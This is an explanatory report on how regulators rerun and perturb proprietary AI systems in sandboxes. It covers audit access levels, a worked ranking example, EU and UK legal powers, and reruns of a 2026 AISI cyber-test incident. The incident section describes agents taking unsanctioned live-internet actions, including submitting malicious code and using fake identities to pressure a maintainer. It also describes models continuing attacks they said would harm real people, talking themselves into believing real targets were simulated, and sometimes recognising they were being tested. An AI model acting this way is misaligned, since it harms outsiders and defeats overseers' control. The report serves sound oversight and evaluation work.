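# Regulator access to rerun and perturb proprietary AI systems in sandbox simulations

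## What does it mean to rerun and perturb a company's AI system?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank products, assess loan applications, remove posts and answer customers' questions. The authorities that supervise those companies have mostly had to judge these systems from documents, interviews, complaints and what any user can see. Some authorities can now run the system itself, under laws and contracts that vary a good deal. They do so in a sandbox simulation, an isolated environment that imitates the system's usual surroundings, so that tests do not affect real people. An investigator can rerun the system on last month's searches or loan applications, change one detail, and compare the results.

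### The model and the deployed system

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a language model that produces text or a ranking model that gives each product a score. Customers usually interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with the instructions, data, tools, filters and settings a company adds to it.

Which version of the system an investigator should run depends on the question. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do. An evaluator testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack may therefore need a version that does not refuse requests, with the filters switched off. To find out why a customer got a harmful answer last Tuesday, an investigator needs the filters, settings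 and data exactly as they were that day.

Sometimes a regulator needs to examine more than the deployed system, as the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) point out in *Auditing algorithms* (2022). An algorithm may recommend that a bank refuse a mortgage, but the regulator cares about the bank's decision, and a member of staff may review the case before the bank makes it.

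### Reruns, perturbations and stress tests

A rerun starts a system again from a recorded starting point, on recorded or reconstructed inputs. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024) calls the most demanding version full reproducibility. A company would have to keep snapshots of all the data, code and operating environment, complete enough to repeat the model's training or to get exactly the same outputs from the same inputs. Many programs also make random choices, so the record has to include the seeds, the numbers from which a program generates those choices. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that cloud services and a simulator's default settings also change over time, until an experiment can no longer be repeated.

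Cohen and colleagues accept that full reproducibility takes a lot of storage, labour and computing power, and that it may rule out some engineering techniques. They would reserve it for systems such as voting machines and power grids, and for companies that have already cheated a government monitor. In other cases, an investigator can run each input many times and compare how often each result appears, though this leaves some statistical uncertainty.

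A perturbation is a deliberate change to one input, setting or component while everything else stays fixed. If the output then changes, the perturbation caused the change. This is difficult to establish from outside the company, because an outsider who changes one thing can never be sure that nothing else changed. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), observes in *Algorithms* (2021) that two people who search for the same term at the same moment may see different results. The service may personalise the results, or may have placed one of the two people in a live experiment (an A/B test), in which some users receive a changed version. In a sandbox simulation, the investigator can hold everything else fixed, and can also change things that no customer can reach, such as a hidden label on a product.

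A stress test runs a system under rare or extreme conditions, such as a market crash or inputs designed to cause trouble, to find where it fails. Ordinary records contain few such cases, so neither rerunning last month's traffic nor observing the service is likely to reveal them. A failure in a stress test proves that the failure can happen, at least in the simulation. A pass proves less because, as the DRCF puts it, the only way to know a machine-learning system's output in all circumstances is to try every possible input, and nobody can do that.

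### What running adds to reading and watching

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms*, which reports on a 2020 workshop, explains that an inspector who sees only policy papers may learn what the company intends but miss what happens on the platform. The workshop also considered tests that an inspector designs and the company runs. Nobody outside the company can verify the results of such tests, which is a good reason for the inspector to control the run, or at least watch it.

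Code is better evidence than policy papers, but reading it is a fairly weak way to audit a system. The CMA compares manual review and static analysis (automated checks on code that is not running) with dynamic analysis, in which the auditor runs the code. It reports that researchers generally accept that dynamic analysis is much more powerful. Reading code does not show how its external dependencies affect its behaviour, and malicious software has survived in open-source programs that anyone could inspect. Dynamic analysis has an even greater advantage for machine learning, because the system's behaviour depends largely on weights (the numbers set by training) and some harms appear only when an algorithm is applied to a particular dataset. Cohen and colleagues say that source code may even be a distraction in such cases.

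Researchers and journalists without access to a company's system often create fake users and record what the service shows them. The CMA supports such work but warns that fake users lack the histories of real consumers, which may affect the algorithm's results. The DRCF adds that testing inputs and outputs can reveal a problem but generally not its cause.

A regulator that runs a system still has to do the reading, because a perturbation can show that a hidden label moves products up a ranking, but not who added the label or why. An isolated test will also miss some behaviour. For instance, pricing algorithms may respond to rivals' algorithms, which respond in turn, and the DRCF thinks such feedback loops can make it impossible to know the live outputs from a test environment.

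### Black-box and white-box access

How much an investigator can perturb depends on access. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. White-box access is the ability to inspect and change a system's inner workings, such as its code, weights or internal state. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, draw finer lines:

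- Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word.
- "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any process on a model through an interface, without being able to copy the weights.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, worked mainly with black-box access. They argue against relying on it, first because there are too many possible inputs to test. An auditor can try only a small fraction and has to guess which ones matter, which tends to miss backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and other failures that ordinary test sets do not contain. Black-box access also does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the rest of the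 system. Worse, a company that knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the system towards failure, rather than searching for them by trial and error as in a black-box audit. The auditor can also fine-tune the system, or briefly train it further, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. With black-box access, an auditor can collect many cases in which the model treats conservative and liberal users alike, but it may still treat them differently in the next case. A white-box analysis showing that the model's internal state did not distinguish the two groups at all would be stronger evidence, though Casper and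 colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal states remain imperfect.

A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, this access works regardless of a system's internal design, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage depends on the auditor having the same deployed system that customers use. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than it first appears.

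When Google lobbied on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, it argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The CMA's view on reading code is fairly close to Google's, but the CMA also held that access to code and data allows a more thorough audit than black-box testing.

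Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers of the most advanced models still often limited outside evaluators to black-box access, sometimes adding the model's written reasoning, and gave them days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes grey- and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and says that third-party access in general depends on the developer's discretion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information and might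 suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

Black-box access can mean two things, and the difference matters for perturbation. It can mean access to the search box that customers use, or to an interface that accepts the complete record on which the system works, including fields that customers never see. An investigator with the second kind of access can learn a great deal without seeing the system's weights.

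### Two meanings of "sandbox", and the parts of one

A sandbox simulation differs from a regulatory sandbox, which is a legal scheme in which a firm tries out a product under supervision and need not involve any simulation. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the concept to UK regulation of financial technology in 2016. Article 57 of the AI Act now provides for such schemes across the EU. It describes a controlled environment for developing, training, testing and validating innovative AI systems for a limited time before they reach the market (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). National authorities originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It also allows the European Commission's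 AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level (CADE Project, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

Official usage does not make clear what a sandbox simulation involves. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a pilot project for "AI regulatory sandbox simulation" in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) found no specific technical definition of an AI sandbox. The term could cover anything from a regular exchange of documents and feedback to a computing environment that a company and a regulator share. Firms often join regulatory sandboxes voluntarily, hoping for legal certainty, and the relationship may be less adversarial than in an audit. A company will probably be less cooperative with an investigator who reruns its product after complaints.

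Singh and colleagues describe a technical sandbox as having eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), and illustrate it with a warehouse robot whose control software runs on a test stand.

| Part | In plain words | The warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| U | The system under test | The control software that the company deploys |
| E | The imitation of its surroundings | A model of the warehouse, plus a real gripper and load |
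| B | The boundary that keeps effects inside | A separate network and a guarded work area |
| C | Everything the experimenter can vary | Positions of objects, artificial delays |
| M | The measuring instruments | Records of force and of the time of each command |
| I | The means of stepping in | A relay that trips if contact exceeds the permitted limits |
| A | The evidence that remains afterwards | The recordings, software version and gripper calibration |
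| R | The risk that remains | Contact with humans, and delays that nobody tested |

The scheme is most useful for spotting what is missing. A complete record of forces cannot support a claim about safe contact if the calibration file is missing from A. An investigator should also report which of the possible variations in C were tested, because readers can easily assume that all of them were. For claims about live use, Singh and colleagues add the rule that a conclusion can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence.

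### An invented example: who comes first in the search results?

In an invented example, an online marketplace sells its own products alongside those of independent sellers and uses a ranking model to order search results. The independent sellers complain that the marketplace favours its own products. An investigator obtains 1,000 stored searches in which both kinds of product compete, together with the model, its settings and the product data from the time of each search.

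The investigator first reruns all 1,000 searches without changing anything. The marketplace's own product comes first in 620 of them, which matches the company's logs. If the numbers had differed, a faulty reconstruction could have explained any later result.

Next comes the perturbation. Each product record contains an ownership flag, and the investigator flips it so that the marketplace's products carry the label of an independent seller. Prices, reviews, stock, delivery scores and random seeds all stay as they were. The same products now come first in 410 searches:

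(620 − 410) / 1,000 = 0.21

The flag therefore accounts for 21 percentage points. Simply comparing the two groups in the logs could not have isolated the flag's effect, because the marketplace's products might also be cheaper or have better reviews.

It would be a mistake to treat the other 410 first places as fair wins. Suppose that the ranker also uses a delivery score, and that the marketplace adds a bonus to this score for its own products. The flip changed the flag but left the stored score alone, bonus included. Let F(o, d) be the number of searches in which the marketplace's product comes first, where o is the ownership that the flag shows and d is the ownership that went into the delivery score (1 for the marketplace, 0 for an independent seller). The two runs gave F(1,1) = 620 and F(0,1) = 410. To measure the whole effect of ownership, the investigator also needs F(0,0), which means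 recalculating every delivery score without the bonus:

F(1,1) − F(0,0) = [F(1,1) − F(0,1)] + [F(0,1) − F(0,0)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, 210 searches. The second is the indirect effect, which the single flip misses. If F(0,0) were 330, ownership would account for 29 percentage points instead of 21. If the marketplace does deliver faster, its products deserve a higher score, so the recalculation should remove the bonus but keep the measured delivery times.

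The CMA cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that alleged something similar about Amazon. According to the report, Amazon's lawyers had rejected a proposal to add profit directly to its search algorithm, and the algorithm instead used proxies that correlated with profitability. If so, an investigator looking for a profit field to change would have found none.

To find proxies, an investigator has to go back to documents, code and interviews, list the ranker's inputs and ask how the company calculates each one. Even that may not be enough, because a trained ranker can infer ownership from a combination of brand, warehouse and sales history, even if no single field records it. The investigator can change several of these inputs together, but will soon be testing products that could not exist, and how the ranker treats them is poor evidence about real searches. Casper and colleagues similarly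 warn that many black-box explanations of the form "the result would have been different if" are misleading, because they do not reliably identify which inputs caused the output.

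## How is an AI agent's behaviour rerun and altered after an incident?

The marketplace's ranking model takes in one search and returns one list, so an investigator can rerun it in seconds. Rerunning an AI agent is much harder. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and every step depends on the results of earlier ones. It may work for a day or more before it does anything wrong.

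The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during one of its tests. AISI is a research organisation within a government department, not a regulator, and it tests models in partnership with their developers. A regulator with similar access could use the same methods, which AISI has published in some detail.

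### The July 2026 incident

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. In late July 2026 it ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

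AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and none of them escaped from its sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents ran on virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's other systems, but the boundary (B in the eight-part scheme from Singh and colleagues) had no similar barrier to protect the outside world.

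Some of the task instructions made matters worse by wrongly forbidding the intended solution, which left the agent with no permitted way to finish. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It then stopped all the runs within an hour.

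AISI concluded that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits. This matters even more in a rerun, because the investigator deliberately recreates the conditions in which the agent misbehaved. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

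### Rerunning the moment before the attack

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software around an agent periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there. Engineers call this compaction. An investigator can conveniently restart the agent from a compaction summary, and can edit the summary to change what the agent appears to have learned so far.

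Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report how a team at AISI used such summaries to rerun the most serious attack:

1. They cut the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and ran the usual compaction process on everything before it.
2. They corrected misleading words. The original summary had called real people "personas", for example, so every version they tested used neutral terms instead.
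3. They added up to 16 further edits. Each suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the agent was on the live internet.
4. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. Another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the responses to the agent's commands, using information from the original transcripts. None of the commands reached the internet.
5. Starting from the same summaries, they also asked the model direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

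The team ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. It chose the edits at random for each level so that the results would not depend on one particular combination. Opus 5 classified the outcomes. A run counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted, or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

### The edits changed the answers but not the attacks

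Once the summary contained about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour on the task did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 samples even with all 16 edits in place.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that ruled the maintainer out of scope, with an instruction not to attack. This had a large effect, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 samples. They acknowledge that an operator would normally put such a rule in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a task) or in the user's request, and their experiment does not show how well the rule would work there.

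The edited summaries were also somewhat contradictory, because they contained evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider but still listed the malicious code change among the next steps. An agent that had really learned all 16 facts might have written a different plan. Investigators who alter a product record face a similar problem, since they can end up testing a product that could not exist. The result is still worrying, because an agent on a long task may well have to reconcile an old plan with new evidence.

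Five other models often continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would harm real people: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 never continued it. The size of the mismatch between answers and actions depends on the question, however. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An investigator comparing a model's answers with its actions should therefore try several wordings.

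The team also examined why Mythos 5 so often answered that the maintainer was simulated. It collected 15 types of invalid argument from the models' answers, all favouring simulation. In the most common, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the date, 2026, was evidence of an artificial environment, although Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026.

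Mythos 5 gave the "simulated" answer more often as the attack went on. New evidence could have explained the increase, so the team had Opus 5 review what the agent had seen since the restart in the 25 runs with all 16 edits. The new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of those runs and supported one in only one run. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusions. Their evidence about the cause is indirect because they had no detailed information about Anthropic's training process.

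### One hundred invented scenarios

All of these reruns start from a single incident. To find out how common the behaviour is, the team automatically generated 100 other hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of long and unsuccessful work. The team then recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the challenge. These tests were fully simulated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AISI used this evaluation on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model.

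| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery of malicious code | Main reason given when the model did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
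| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to read the zeros. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mainly because it saw practical barriers, so it might attempt it against an easier target. Opus 5.5's result is more reassuring because it was the only model that never developed and tested an attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it ran out of room for text before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

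Järviniemi and colleagues list several limitations. They tested only cybersecurity tasks, and much of their evidence is reasoning and answers from the models under investigation, which nobody can fully verify. Some models also showed awareness of being in a simulation or recognised the purpose of the test. GPT-6 Astra did so often enough that the team excluded it from the main analysis of the incident.

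### Anthropic's reruns of the same incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's investigation report. The two teams shared findings during their work, so neither report is a fully independent check on the other. Both organisations also had an interest in the findings, because Anthropic developed the model and AISI ran the test. AISI is giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts for a separate review.

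Anthropic replayed the transcript of the most serious run many times without real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, that share fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" builds up.

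Different starting points probably explain much of why Anthropic found a fall from 83% to 13% while AISI found that 16 edits made no difference. AISI restarted the agent when it had already approached the maintainer and was about to submit the code, which is closer to Anthropic's replays from the middle of the attack. The edits also differed. Anthropic put a warning into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI changed the facts in a summary. Adding AISI's facts at an early point and Anthropic's warning at a late one could separate these two explanations.

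The result a regulator sees can therefore depend largely on the choice of restart point. A company could rerun an incident from an early point, add a warning and truthfully report that the agent attacked only 13% of the time. An investigator should ask for results from several restart points or choose the points independently.

Anthropic and AISI also disagree about why newer models began the attack less often. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model each began it in at most 13% of cases. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic sees better alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend) as a possible reason. AISI does not confidently attribute the fall to training, because the newer models more often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios.

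Anthropic also says that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart to Mythos 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI's experiments do not test this claim, because AISI ran them with the classifiers off. A regulator interested in the deployed system would have to rerun the incident with the classifiers on.

Reruns had already changed Anthropic's account of some earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during the company's own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic said, based on the models' written reasoning, that Claude had apparently mistaken its targets for part of a simulation. In a September assessment, it acknowledged that this claim had been too strong and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Part of the evidence came from "resampling", Anthropic's term for rerunning a model from a chosen point and editing the evidence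 in front of it. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

In another of these incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky, which a reader could not have learned from the original transcript alone.

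### What an investigator needs to keep

AISI could rerun the July incident because it had run the original test and kept the records. When an agent misbehaves inside a company, the investigator depends on whatever the company has stored. A useful record would include:

- The exact version of the model. A company may update a model without changing the name that customers see, and the old version has to remain available to run.
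- The complete instructions, including the system prompt and the task. Without them, AISI could not have found the error that put the intended solution off limits.
- The agent's memory, meaning every compaction summary and any notes or files that the agent left for itself. One misleading word in a summary can affect hours of later work.
- Every command and every response from a tool, with the time. AISI and GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, removed material that the agent had left there. They were right to do so, but afterwards only the records could show what the agent had seen.
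- The settings, such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), any random seeds, the amount of reasoning allowed, the limits on turns and text, and which filters were on.
- The model's full written reasoning. Some services give users only a summary, which a separate model writes.

Summarised reasoning can badly mislead an investigator. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replications with it, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts contained refusals to continue, depending on the model. They think the refusals came from the model that writes the summaries. Someone who saw only those summaries could conclude that the agent had declined the task when it was still working on it.

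If some tool responses are missing, an investigator can have a simulator write plausible ones, as both AISI and Anthropic did. The investigator should then report which parts are reconstructed, because an agent may react to a small mistake in a made-up response.

A company has to keep records routinely because nobody knows in advance which run will need investigating. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search for its own incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some from other runs with internet access. It found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A regulator that asks for "all relevant transcripts" should therefore also ask how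 the company searched for them.

These records may contain passwords, personal data and working attack methods. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers analyse the unredacted transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies.

### Why a perfect record may not give the same run

Even with all of this material, a language model may not produce the same text again. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random. Recording the seed should make that choice repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token, but in practice the text can still differ.

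One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose that a machine keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first sum, the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. In the second, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations across many processors, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many other users' requests the machine is handling. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues from different text. For an agent, one different token can mean a different command, which brings back a different response.

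The longer the run, the more likely a rerun is to depart from the original. If the chance of departing is 1 in 10,000 at each token, the chance that the rerun still matches after 50,000 tokens is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%. Engineers can prevent many of these differences by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of calculation, though doing so usually slows the model down. An outsider who uses a company's ordinary interface can't control these things. In AISI's experiments, a second language model wrote the tool responses, which added another source of variation.

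### How many reruns are enough?

An investigator usually has to estimate how often an agent does something, rather than recreate one run exactly. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of samples. Mythos 5 continued its attack after the explicit instruction in 3 of 25 samples, or 12%, but with so few samples the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 31%.

A result of 0 out of 25 would not have shown that the instruction always works. If the true rate is p, the chance of 25 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^25. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

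(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.11

A model that attacks 11% of the time would still pass all 25 tests about once in 20 attempts. The 11% is a one-sided upper limit. A two-sided interval, like the one from 3% to 31%, would have an upper limit of about 14%.

The same calculation in reverse gives good evidence that the true rate before the explicit instruction, when all 25 samples contained attacks, was at least 89%. Twenty-five samples are therefore enough to establish that the instruction made a big difference, but far too few for a regulator to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

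If an agent misbehaves 12% of the time, a single rerun will show no misbehaviour 88% of the time, and five reruns will all show none slightly more than half the time. To rule out a misbehaviour rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an investigator needs 299 runs without misbehaviour. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the classifier labels them correctly. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% on the 100 scenarios comes from one run in 300. A single wrong label could account for it, so a person should read that run's transcript.

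An investigator also learns less from repeating a scenario than from running a new one. Mythos 5's rate of 60% comes from 100 scenarios with five runs each. If all 500 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the team would effectively have only 100 samples, and the margin would be about 10 points. In that case, running the same scenarios another 50 times would not reduce the margin.

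The July test is a poor basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions. It did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but some of those runs had faulty instructions. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

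## Which laws let a regulator run a company's AI system?

AISI had Anthropic's cooperation when it reran the July incident, but a regulator investigating an unwilling company needs a legal power. Several EU and UK laws now provide one. Some let the regulator run the system itself, while others only let it order the company to run a test and report the results, which is less work for the regulator but leaves the company in charge of the run.

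The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission enforces it through its AI Office, together with national authorities. Two older EU laws cover online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other risks on platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with the market power of the biggest digital companies, known as gatekeepers. In the UK, the CMA has powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), and the communications regulator, Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act 2023.

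| Power | Whose systems | Who runs the test | Maximum penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose AI models | The Commission or its experts | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Articles 74 and 77 | High-risk AI systems | A national authority | Set by each member state within the Act's limits |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and AI systems in very large platforms | Probably the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily payments |
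| DSA, Articles 69 and 72 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Not specified | 1% of turnover, plus daily payments |
| DMA, Articles 21 and 23 | Mainly gatekeepers | Not specified | 1% of turnover, plus daily payments |
| DMCC Act, section 69(5) | Anyone with information relevant to the CMA's digital markets work | The company | 1% of turnover, plus daily payments |
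| Online Safety Act, section 100 | Regulated online services | The company, while Ofcom watches | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Under the DMA, a gatekeeper can pay less for refusing a test than for failing one. It risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the main rules, compared with up to 1% for withholding an algorithm. Continued refusal can also bring daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or 5% of annual turnover for each year of refusal. At the maximum rates, the fine for withholding and the daily payments would together take almost two years to reach 10%.

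### Article 92: the Commission runs the model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on two grounds. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the documents and answers it has already obtained are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office does not have to try documents first when it investigates systemic risks.

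In either case the Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must give its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. Under Article 2 of this Regulation, the Commission may request:

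- an API, or the provider's internal access to the model
- the source code and the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access "to inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction with the model

The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This covers all three levels Charnock and colleagues proposed, including the white-box access that outside evaluators have rarely had.

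The last item on the list amounts to a power to perturb the system, which an evaluator could use to restart an agent from an edited summary, as AISI did with Mythos 5. The Regulation does not define "system state", so a provider might argue that the term covers the agent's memory and tools but not the numbers inside the model as it runs. That argument looks weak because the Commission can also ask for the weights.

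The Commission can demand only access that is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If an API is enough to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, the Commission would struggle to justify asking for the weights. Within those limits, the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter because an evaluator who needs thousands of runs to rule out a rare fault can do little with an interface that allows 100 requests a day.

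The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs would reveal the test cases and let a company correct only those outputs, a risk that Casper and colleagues raised. Without logs, the provider has no record of its own to dispute a result with, so the Commission's records have to be complete enough for someone else to repeat the run.

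The Regulation, including Article 92, does not require a provider to keep a retired model in working order. If the AI Office spends several months on information requests and dialogue, the version that caused an incident may no longer be available by the time the Office asks for access.

### Who the experts are, and how a provider can reply

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 4 of the Regulation, it can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

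To judge an expert's independence, the Commission considers any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The contracts factor may cause difficulties, because the people with the most experience of testing advanced models have often gained it by working with the developers. Under the Regulation, however, such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert.

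A provider can object to an expert in a reasoned submission. The Commission may end the appointment in response if the provider has "manifestly and unequivocally" proved that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Few objections are likely to meet that standard.

If the Commission is considering a fine, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages. Proportionate annexes that serve only as evidence do not count towards the limit. Fifty pages should be enough for legal argument, but 21 days is a short time to repeat a large set of agent runs and show that the evaluators made a mistake. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. It can see the evidence against it under rules that also protect other companies' secrets.

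In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for this procedure. It can do this if a first look suggests an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety.

### So far the Commission has asked questions

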